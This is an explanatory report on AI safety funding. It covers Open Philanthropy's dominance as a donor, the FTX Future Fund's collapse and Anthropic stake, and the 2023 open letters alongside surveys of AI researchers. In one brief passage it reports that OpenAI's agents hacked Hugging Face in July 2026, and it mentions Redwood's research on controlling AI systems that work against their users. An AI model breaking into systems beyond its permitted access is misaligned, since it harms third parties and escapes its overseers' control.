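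Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to advise many rich donors, and it turned its programmes into funds that others could join. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures therefore still supplied about four-fifths of the money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the name change that the outside donors had mostly given to global health, so Good Ventures probably supplied an even larger share of the AI safety money.

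For years, AI safety was a fairly small part of Open Philanthropy's work, accounting for about $336 million (12%) of the first $2.8 billion or so. By 2025 its share was about a third. Global health funding did not fall in absolute terms. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts Coefficient's commitments to GiveWell's recommended programmes at $4.5 billion over three years, including $1 billion for 2026.

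### How much the field received

No single data series covers the whole period. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, collects earlier estimates and adds up grants from funders' public databases. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, lists what each major funder gave in 2025 and what it may give in 2026. Coefficient Giving reports its own totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

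The total for 2014 was probably a few million dollars at most, since the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017.

| Year | Estimate | Source and method | Largest funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.2 million | One year's share of the Future of Life Institute grants, with nothing else included | Musk, about five-sixths of that programme |
| 2017 | $9 million | Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of all spending | Not given |
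| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, using Open Philanthropy's grants database | Not given |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Toby Ord's range for spending on AI risk | Not given |
| 2023 | $80 million | Sum of the three main funds in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Open Philanthropy, 57% |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's own commitments, with no other funder included | Not applicable |
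| 2025 | $554 million | Sum of eight funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | Coefficient, 72% |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion (expected) | Sum of nine funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | Coefficient, 56% |

These figures measure different things, so a growth rate calculated from the first row to the last would be misleading. The OpenAI grant alone was more than three times the 2017 total, so the estimate for that year must have left out most or all of it. The jump after 2023 may also be largely due to a change in definition. For 2024, Coefficient reports $46 million for technical research alone and $168 million when security and field-building are included.

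Funders count a grant when they promise it, but the recipient may spend it over several years. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley $11 million to last five years. Annual totals therefore fluctuate, and when funding is growing quickly they exceed what the field is spending.

The recent growth is real, though. Coefficient's own figures, which use one definition throughout, rise from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

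Donor concentration was highest in 2025. A standard way to measure it is to square each funder's share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the result. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, so a lower number means funding is more concentrated. The number was about 2.1 for 2023, 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026.

The improvement in 2026 depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. One is $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. The bulletin gets this number by doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year. Not all of Longview's money goes to AI safety, since *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* also describes its work on nuclear weapons. The other number is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 65%.

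The funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Open Philanthropy supplied about half the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, and it helped pay Longview's early running costs. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are backing a new fund, Lightcone Commons. According to the bulletin, such overlaps hardly change the totals. That is probably right, but an applicant who counts eleven funders may have far fewer independent sources of money.

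Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the most important alternative funder for much of this period. It started in 2019 and gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than a third of that year's total. In 2026 it expects to give $20 million to $40 million, about 2% of the total. Tallinn's giving has stayed roughly level while Coefficient's has multiplied.

### Governments and companies

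Governments have also paid for AI safety. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, more than all three philanthropic funds gave that year. This comparison slightly overstates the government's contribution, because the money was for more than one year's work and the taskforce also dealt with regulation and international coordination.

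Company spending is much harder to measure, because companies pay for safety research out of the same budgets as everything else. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates it by multiplying the number of safety researchers at a company by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, this comes to $32 million a year (range: $19 million to $54 million), less than half of what philanthropists gave in 2023.

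The estimate is probably too low even for its time. Its multiplier comes from two non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, whose total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. AI companies spend far more than either on computing. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic had 164 employees, so it doesn't reflect what the companies spend now.

The contribution of university research is even more uncertain. The same author estimates that it adds between $220,000 and $64 million a year beyond grants from the usual donors, with a best guess of about $1 million. Almost all of the difference comes from whether to count researchers who work on making AI systems reliable or understandable but never mention advanced AI. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for most AI safety research if that work is excluded, but a modest part if it is included.

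The companies' charitable giving was very small until recently. OpenAI's non-profit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including two AI safety grants totaling just under $2 million, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That was about 1% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in the same year.

### What the money built

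In the early years, few people knew how to do AI safety research, so Open Philanthropy could not simply buy more of it. Berger recalls a shortage of talent and of clear ideas about what would help. Most of the money therefore went to training programmes and new research centres, which were free to try different approaches.

The best-documented example is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to its forerunner, a side project by students connected with Stanford to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By the summer of 2023, 460 people were applying for about 60 places. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and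 security.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of MATS's effect than it seems, because a programme that rejects more than 90% of applicants will mostly choose people who already have the skills and determination to enter the field. A fairer test would compare applicants it only just admitted with those it only just rejected. Berger, who reports the figure, also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. Still, MATS began as a student project and became a main route into the field, and $250,000 was a very low price for helping that happen.

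Besides Russell's centre, Open Philanthropy backed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works on policy rather than technical research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* says it is fairly certain that most academic AI safety groups depend on Open Philanthropy and similar funders. Many of these groups would shrink quickly if one or two donors withdrew.

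Independent research groups have received the largest recent grants. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $6.9 million in 2023 and, in 2026, $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

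In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. A company could not credibly do this job for itself. Greenblatt drew on expertise that Redwood had built up over years of grants, long before anyone knew such an investigation would be necessary.

Coefficient says that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. This overstates its role in starting the field, because Oxford, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute were already active with money from James Martin, Peter Thiel, Tallinn and Musk, but it seems fair as a description of the field's growth. In the years that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers, Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $336 million, compared with $53 million from SFF. Tallinn supported several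 of the same groups, including Redwood, and might have given them more if Open Philanthropy had not existed. But his fortune was about $900 million, so he would have had to give away more than a third of it to replace Open Philanthropy's funding.

Each extra dollar probably achieves less now than in 2015. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its work. It encourages grantees to raise salaries to compete with AI companies. Higher salaries may be the only way to hire the best researchers, but some of the new money will then go to paying the same people more.

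### Public money from the National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy also tried to bring government money into the field. The National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024 on its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with $5 million coming from Open Philanthropy and $15 million from public funds.

The effect of Open Philanthropy's $5 million depends on what the NSF would have done without it. At best, the gift brought in the other $15 million, which was public money. At worst, the NSF would have paid for the entire programme anyway, and the gift only freed $5 million for other research.

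The NSF did not need Open Philanthropy's money, since its own share was about $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $1 billion it spends on computer science. The offer could still have helped officials choose this topic over equally deserving ones, but some of them were already interested, since an NSF programme director had contacted Russell after the 2015 open letter. Open Philanthropy probably brought in some public money, but much less than three dollars for each dollar it gave.

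The programme's description was written in terms any computer scientist could accept. It called for systems that stay safe in conditions their designers never tested, and for ways to examine a model's internal logic for behaviour that outside tests miss. Many researchers were already studying these problems without thinking of themselves as part of AI safety. They could join easily, but they could also easily relabel existing work, as Open Philanthropy had feared with the 2015 grants. The larger benefit may have been to the field's standing, because university departments recognise an NSF grant as a mark of quality and probably value it more than a grant from a billionaire's foundation.

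### The case against one large donor

A dominant funder's mistakes are hard for anyone else to correct. Suppose a funder wrongly rejects 40% of good but unusual proposals. If it is the only funder, 40 out of 100 such proposals go unfunded. If there are three funders with that same error rate and they judge independently, all three reject only about 6 in 100 (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the second and third follow the first, 40 still go unfunded.

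Having more funders also makes it easier for bad projects to get funded. If each funder wrongly accepts 10% of harmful proposals, a single funder would support 10 out of every 100, while at least one of three independent funders would support about 27. This is a serious concern in AI safety, where people disagree about which research is harmful. For example, a reader of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* argued that some work on understanding AI models may increase the danger by making them more useful. Relying on one main donor is therefore not always bad, but it makes the field depend heavily on one organisation's judgement.

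Coefficient's own figures show how much influence it has. Berger says its technical AI safety team had a slow start in 2024. In early 2025 the team published a detailed request for proposals on its priority research directions, and its giving rose from $46 million to $157 million. Anyone who needed money that year had an obvious reason to work on one of those directions. Berger thinks the team was responding to better AI systems, which had made safety experiments more practical. He may well be right, and the team's more than 200 grants suggest that it funded a range of research. But because Coefficient supplies more than half of the field's money, many people in the field are held back when its team has a slow year.

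Berger is aware of the danger and warns his staff against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees almost like subcontractors in the funder's plan. He says Coefficient backs a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. In the same letter, though, he asks staff to take responsibility for whole problems and to help create organisations to solve them, and he admits that these aims conflict. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient approved $10 million just 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The NSF and other public bodies would find it hard to match this speed.

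Open Philanthropy could fund work that fitted no university department, unlike the academic funders that had frustrated the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers who depend on a donor have reason to be grateful for this flexibility. Having only one donor may leave a field narrower than it would be with ten, but still broader than it would be with none.

Tallinn, the second-largest private donor in 2023, has different priorities. He wants to restrict AI with measures such as speed limits, licences for data centres and off-switches. His fund accounted for only 2% of the total, so a group that depends on it would find it hard to grow as fast as Coefficient's grantees.

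### Criticism and dependence

Money can also discourage people from speaking freely. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, a newsletter from November 2026, alleges that AI safety organisations avoid criticising Anthropic because they fear losing future funding and jobs. It calls Anthropic's leaders "roughly" the field's sole funder. This appears to conflict with the bulletin, in which the largest funder by far is Coefficient, whose money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, but the couple moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, as Forbes India reported.

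Researchers could still be afraid of offending people who might fund them next year, even if nobody has threatened them, and their silence would leave no record. The Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and still organised a public statement against Anthropic, which more than 1,000 people signed. But it is among the best-known groups in the field, and a new group with a single grant has more to lose.

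### The divide between safety and ethics

Critics also complain that donors have pulled AI safety away from AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Some ethics researchers argue that focusing on speculative disasters diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already hurting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how far apart safety and ethics researchers are.

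The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Keyword lists and then a language model narrowed these to 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one camp, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners at random.

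The 83.1% figure seems to leave out many of the people most likely to bridge the gap. It exactly matches the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) if it counts only collaborations between authors who have never mixed the two subjects. The divide is real, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) had mixed the subjects at least a little. Collaboration between the two camps depends on fairly few people, though. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

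None of this shows that money caused the divide, and Roytburg and Miller did not test whether it did. Safety researchers tend to treat AI as an engineering problem of controlling a system, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the system serves. People with such different questions might publish separately no matter who funded them. Stronger evidence would come from comparing researchers who won an Open Philanthropy grant with similar ones who narrowly missed out, to see whether the winners stopped coauthoring papers with ethics researchers.

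There is also little sign that safety has pushed ethics out of the conferences. The study found 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers. Most of the money Good Ventures spends on AI safety would probably not have gone to AI ethics otherwise, because its other main causes are health in poor countries and the welfare of farm animals. The complaint is more plausible for talent and attention. A student who is good at machine learning and wants to prevent harm can now find a well-paid fellowship in AI safety, and may never seriously consider AI ethics.

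### Where the fortunes come from

Because the field depends on one couple, it also depends on the value of what they own. The first grants came from a Facebook fortune, so a setback in AI would not have affected them. Chen (2026), who founded a platform for small AI safety grants, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Moskovitz and Tallinn now have much of their wealth in AI. He asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years.

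Future donors may be even more exposed to AI company valuations. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth. This is an exaggeration for Redwood, whose grants came through a funder that supported AI safety work before the boom, but it could be true of much of the money that arrives next.

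A commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be worth less in such a world. This makes sense if the crash happens because AI has stopped improving. But if investors merely lose patience with companies that spend too much, AI systems could keep getting more capable while safety researchers ran out of money.

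## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, worth $32 billion at its peak, went bankrupt, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune within days. It emerged that he had been spending customers' money. He was a large donor to AI safety and probably the best-known supporter of effective altruism, so the field lost his funding and was embarrassed to have taken it.

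### A donor and a public face

Bankman-Fried graduated from MIT in 2014 and spent three years as a trader at Jane Street. He later founded FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Alameda at first required its staff to donate at least half their salaries, and FTX gave away 1% of its fees. Bankman-Fried had donated between $50 million and $100 million by February 2022. He said he would eventually give most of his fortune to longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future, partly by preventing an AI catastrophe.

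Sam Bankman-Fried's fame came mostly from business and politics. He testified before Congress, and FTX advertised during the Super Bowl and hired celebrity endorsers, including the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). FTX and its executives spent or pledged hundreds of millions of dollars on political and charitable contributions, consultants, media outlets and property, according to New York Times reporting in the NZ Herald.

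Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism movement also added to each other's credibility. Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, ran Bankman-Fried's foundation. William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped start the movement, worked on the foundation's main fund. Anyone who trusted the two men's judgement had a reason to trust Bankman-Fried, and his wealth made the movement look successful.

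### What AI safety received

In December 2022 the New York Times found that Bankman-Fried and his associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*. But about $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, and the other recipients shared roughly $30 million. The total therefore greatly overstates how much he donated to AI safety.

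Anthropic does safety research, but it also builds the kind of powerful AI systems that worry safety researchers, and an investor, unlike a donor, expects his money back. Bankman-Fried said in an October 2026 interview from prison, The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts*, that he had backed Anthropic because it took seriously "the duty to have a positive impact", and that it had been far from a sure bet. His money probably mattered more to Anthropic in 2021 than it would have two years later, when Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion between them. His largest effect on AI may therefore have been to help build a leading AI company.

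Most of Sam Bankman-Fried's grants to AI safety came from the FTX Future Fund. *Announcing the Future Fund*, published in February 2022, promised at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. AI accounted for $20 million, less than the $34 million for effective altruism itself or the $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes. Still, $20 million in four months was a quarter of what the three main AI safety funds gave in all of 2023.

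| How the fund found projects | All grants and investments | Those in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting: more than 100 people with their own budgets | 168, for $31 million | 60, for $11 million |
| Open call: more than 1,700 applications | 69, for $26 million | 15, for $5 million |
| The fund's own staff | 25, for $73 million | 1, for $5 million |

Regranting was the most unusual of these methods. The fund gave people it trusted budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to recommend grants, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One regrant gave $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. Another paid for up to 100 students to spend nine weeks learning about machine learning and AI safety. Through its open call, the fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on the theory of alignment.

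Some of this money probably paid for work that would not have happened otherwise. Beckstead and colleagues thought that they would not have heard of most of the regranted projects on their own, and that the best projects their staff found would mostly have been funded anyway. About three-quarters of the AI money went through regranting and the open call, compared with less than half of the fund's money overall. But the fund was judging its own work after only four months, and a project it had not heard of might still have found another donor.

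### The bankruptcy and the grants

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with an $8 billion shortfall in customer funds. The Future Fund's leaders had resigned the day before. Grantees could no longer expect the money they had been promised, and those already paid might have to return what they had received, as Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) pointed out that week.

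It was unclear at the time how much the fund had paid out. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts its grants at around $100 million in total, which is less than the June figure, perhaps because the June figure included investments. FTX's foundation and related charities claimed to have given $190 million to all causes. Individuals were presumably most at risk, since the fund had made more than 30 grants to help people train or change careers, and someone who has given up a job can't easily wait for another funder.

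A bankrupt company's estate can often reclaim gifts the company made while insolvent, because the company received nothing of equal value in return. Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new managers considered recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. This was more than the centre received from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Such a claim does harm well before a court rules on it, because a cautious charity will leave the money unspent in case it has to pay it back.

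Other donors replaced some of the lost funding. Fundraisers for a group of effective altruist charities said that a few donors had given more to make up for FTX, while most had changed their giving little. In October 2023, Skoglund and Jona described a growing number of new grantmakers but also found gaps in funding.

Losing the Future Fund left AI safety much more dependent on Open Philanthropy. If the fund had kept giving at the pace of its first four months, it would have spent about $60 million on AI in 2023. Adding that to what the three main funds gave would have raised the effective number of equal-sized funders from about 2.1 to 3.0. This assumes the other funders would have given the same amounts, but Open Philanthropy might have spent more on other causes if FTX had stayed in business.

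### The Anthropic shares

The shares in Anthropic passed to the bankruptcy estate. By early 2024 they made up about 7.8% of the company, down from nearly 14%, because Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors. A court approved their sale that February, after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* lists the main buyers in the first round. An Abu Dhabi investment company paid $500 million. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, paid $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity paid $50 million. FTX had reportedly ruled out selling to investors from Saudi Arabia. It sold the remaining shares that spring for just over $450 million, which brought the total to $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times the original investment.

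Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. At that day's closing price, FTX's stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $43 billion, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). Shortly before the listing, the Financial Times had estimated $37 billion, on the basis that new share issues would have reduced the stake to about 2.5%. The Economist suggested $160 billion in October, but it seems to have applied FTX's original 8% stake to Anthropic's new value and ignored the later share issues.

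Even $43 billion is about 24 times what the main funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. This sum should not be counted as a loss to the field, because Bankman-Fried bought the shares with money taken from customers, who had a much stronger claim to the profit than any charity. The trial judge compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction and 25-year sentence. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely meant to return it, according to Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*.

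Criticism of the estate for selling its Anthropic shares too early relies mostly on hindsight. Its job was to repay people who had already waited more than a year, not to speculate on AI with their money. It eventually planned to pay out between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, of which the Anthropic sale supplied 8% or 9%. By March 2026 most customers had recovered all or nearly all of what FTX owed them, valued at November 2022 prices, but they missed the later rise in the value of their cryptocurrency and the Anthropic shares.

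### The damage among members and the public

Effective altruism's members were upset but mostly kept their beliefs. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, asked 1,312 of them about the crisis. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that average satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than people remembered it being before the crisis. Among the 951 people who rated both periods, 43% rated their current satisfaction lower than before the crisis, and only 4% rated it higher.

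The crisis made 58% of respondents concerned about the movement's central organisations, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. Almost a third said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders. This distinction is sensible, because Bankman-Fried's fraud was evidence about the judgement of the people who had promoted him, but not about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Respondents who gave more priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less concerned about the crisis, perhaps because they were more committed to the movement or more reluctant to criticise the donor who had favoured their causes.

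A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, found that average satisfaction was slightly lower still, at 6.77 compared with 6.99. However, the crisis was no longer the main complaint. Of the people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important one and 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. The survey had only 398 respondents, and people who had left in disgust were unlikely to have taken it.

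People's behavior suggests more damage than their survey answers do. New pledges through Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate a share of their income, fell by about 70% in 2023. The movement's newsletter had been gaining nearly 300 subscribers a month but stopped growing. The scandal may not explain all of this, because FTX had also paid for some of the movement's outreach, and a bestseller by MacAskill had made 2022 an unusually good year for publicity.

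Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism for FTX's collapse to change. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of survey results from 2023, reports that about 99% of Americans who had heard of the movement did not mention FTX when asked about it. Of 233 university students who had encountered effective altruism, 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. However, Americans who knew about both effective altruism and FTX thought much worse of the movement, by about 1.5 standard deviations, but the group was so small that this estimate is very uncertain.

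### Whether AI safety suffered too

None of these surveys asked what people thought of AI safety work or singled out AI researchers or officials, whose opinions matter more to the field than the average student's. The press did link the collapse to AI. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, called it the biggest story in AI that week because of Bankman-Fried's donations.

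Donors seem to have distinguished AI safety from the movement that had promoted it. The fundraisers' best guess in 2023 was that the scandal had hardly affected donations to specific causes but had mildly to moderately reduced funding for building up effective altruism. One organisation reported more interest from donors. This evidence is anecdotal, and fundraisers have a reason to sound confident.

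Officials did not lose interest in AI risk either. The British government announced its £100 million AI taskforce only five months after the bankruptcy. Some people in effective altruism claimed that FTX had unusually alarmed policy circles. This is plausible, since Bankman-Fried had spent heavily on politics and some lawmakers were getting rid of his contributions. But an official could worry about being seen with his former grantees and still take AI risk seriously.

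The scandal's effect on AI safety is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. Public interest in AI soared, and far more people had a reason to listen to warnings about it. The scandal might have slowed the growth of AI safety's reputation without causing a visible decline. At most, the evidence rules out damage large enough to outweigh the effect of ChatGPT.

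### Losing the money and losing face

Losing a donor can be very harmful even when nobody has done anything wrong. Nuclear winter research, for example, lost most of its funding after the Cold War. To judge how much the FTX fraud itself hurt AI safety, we need to separate its effect on other donors from the loss of FTX's money.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives a rough sense of scale, raised about $2.2 million through its public donation platform in the first nine months of 2023. Even if the scandal had scared away another $2.2 million, the loss would have been a small fraction of the roughly $60 million that the Future Fund might have spent on AI in a year. That assumption is pessimistic, because total donations across all the platform's funds were down only 23% from the year before. In the short term, then, the loss of FTX's money was probably a much bigger problem for AI safety than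 the reputational damage. The fundraisers also thought that the biggest effect by far was that FTX had stopped donating.

Over a longer period, it is less clear whether the lost money or the damage to reputation matters more. A new donor can replace lost money in a year or two, but a talented student who decides that the movement is a fraud may never apply for a fellowship, and nobody will record that loss. The scandal also gave opponents of AI safety groups an easy way to attack them through their donors.

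### What organisations did differently

The most visible change was that some people stopped using the name "effective altruism". In the survey a year after the collapse, 31% of respondents said they had dropped the name while still promoting the movement's ideas or projects, and another 15% said they had temporarily stopped promoting effective altruism at all. AI safety groups could drop the name more easily than the movement itself could, because they could describe their work without it.

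Changes in how the movement ran itself were harder to see. In mid-2023 one member complained that he knew of no major reform its leaders had proposed or carried out, and that several had gone quiet, citing legal reasons. At the end of that year, 46% of survey respondents wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it had, and 26% did not. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and courses, was well below trust in Open Philanthropy.

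The centre's progress report for 2025, *Building sustainable momentum*, claims that participation grew by 20% to 25% at every level, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. These are the centre's own figures for its own programmes, but they suggest that the two-year fall in participation was temporary.

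## The open letters of 2023

Four months after FTX went bankrupt, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Many of the other signatories were AI scientists, whose opinion should count for more with their colleagues than Hawking's or Musk's did, so the two texts are a fair test of what endorsements by experts can do.

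### A long letter and a short one

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, calls on all AI labs to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and cover every major developer. The letter calls on governments to impose the pause if the companies do not agree to it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them.

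In the rest of the letter, FLI called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public funding for technical safety research. The letter covered more than extinction. It raised propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control of civilisation, and its notes cited critics of language models such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru alongside Nick Bostrom.

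By the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) count, 31,810 people have signed its open letter. The most eminent AI scientist among them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the institute he founded, dates his signature to 29 March. Elon Musk also signed, and FLI's newsletter that week named Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories.

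The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asks for much less. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but proposes no policy. The centre classes more than half of the first 50 signatories as AI scientists, starting with the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. The rest are "notable figures" such as Bill Gates, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has studied nuclear winter. None is an actor or a musician. The labels don't show that 20 of the 50, including 12 of the scientists, ran, co-founded or worked for companies that build AI.

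Several signatories had been interested in AI safety for years. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had helped organise FLI's 2015 conference, as had Peter Norvig and Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell had co-written the letter that followed it. Their signatures in 2023 therefore do not show that they had just changed their minds. Donors had also supported the groups that collected the signatures. Musk had funded FLI's first grants, and the Center for AI Safety took millions of dollars from FTX and Open Philanthropy, so the endorsements of 2023 were partly a product of earlier gifts.

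The centre deliberately kept its statement short. It thought people found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and it wanted to create common knowledge, where people share a view and know that others know they share it. Like the 2015 letter, the statement could make private worries safer to voice without changing anyone's opinion of how dangerous AI is.

### What researchers thought before and after

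AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, twice before the letters and twice after. The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The figures for the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last column gives the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

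| Survey | Researchers | Want safety research to have more priority | Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar | Even odds of machines beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | Not given | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 10% | 2042 |

Almost all of the increase in support for safety research came before the letters. It may also have ended before ChatGPT's release, since *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, had already found 68% support. That survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so the two results are not quite comparable. Still, the timing suggests that slower influences, such as grants, conversations with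 colleagues and progress in AI itself, did more than any open letter.

The change from 69% to 70% is too small to distinguish from sampling error, which would allow for anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 5 even if all 738 people in the 2022 survey answered this question. However, the question asked whether society should give safety research more priority than it currently does, and funding was rising. A researcher whose views had not changed might therefore have thought the priority was high enough by 2023. The share could stay level only if some people had raised their idea of how much was enough or had not noticed the new money.

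The May statement was about extinction, and the survey results on that subject are more discouraging for its organisers. Five months after Hinton and Bengio signed it, researchers' average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 16.2%, up from 15.7% the year before, and the median did not change. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

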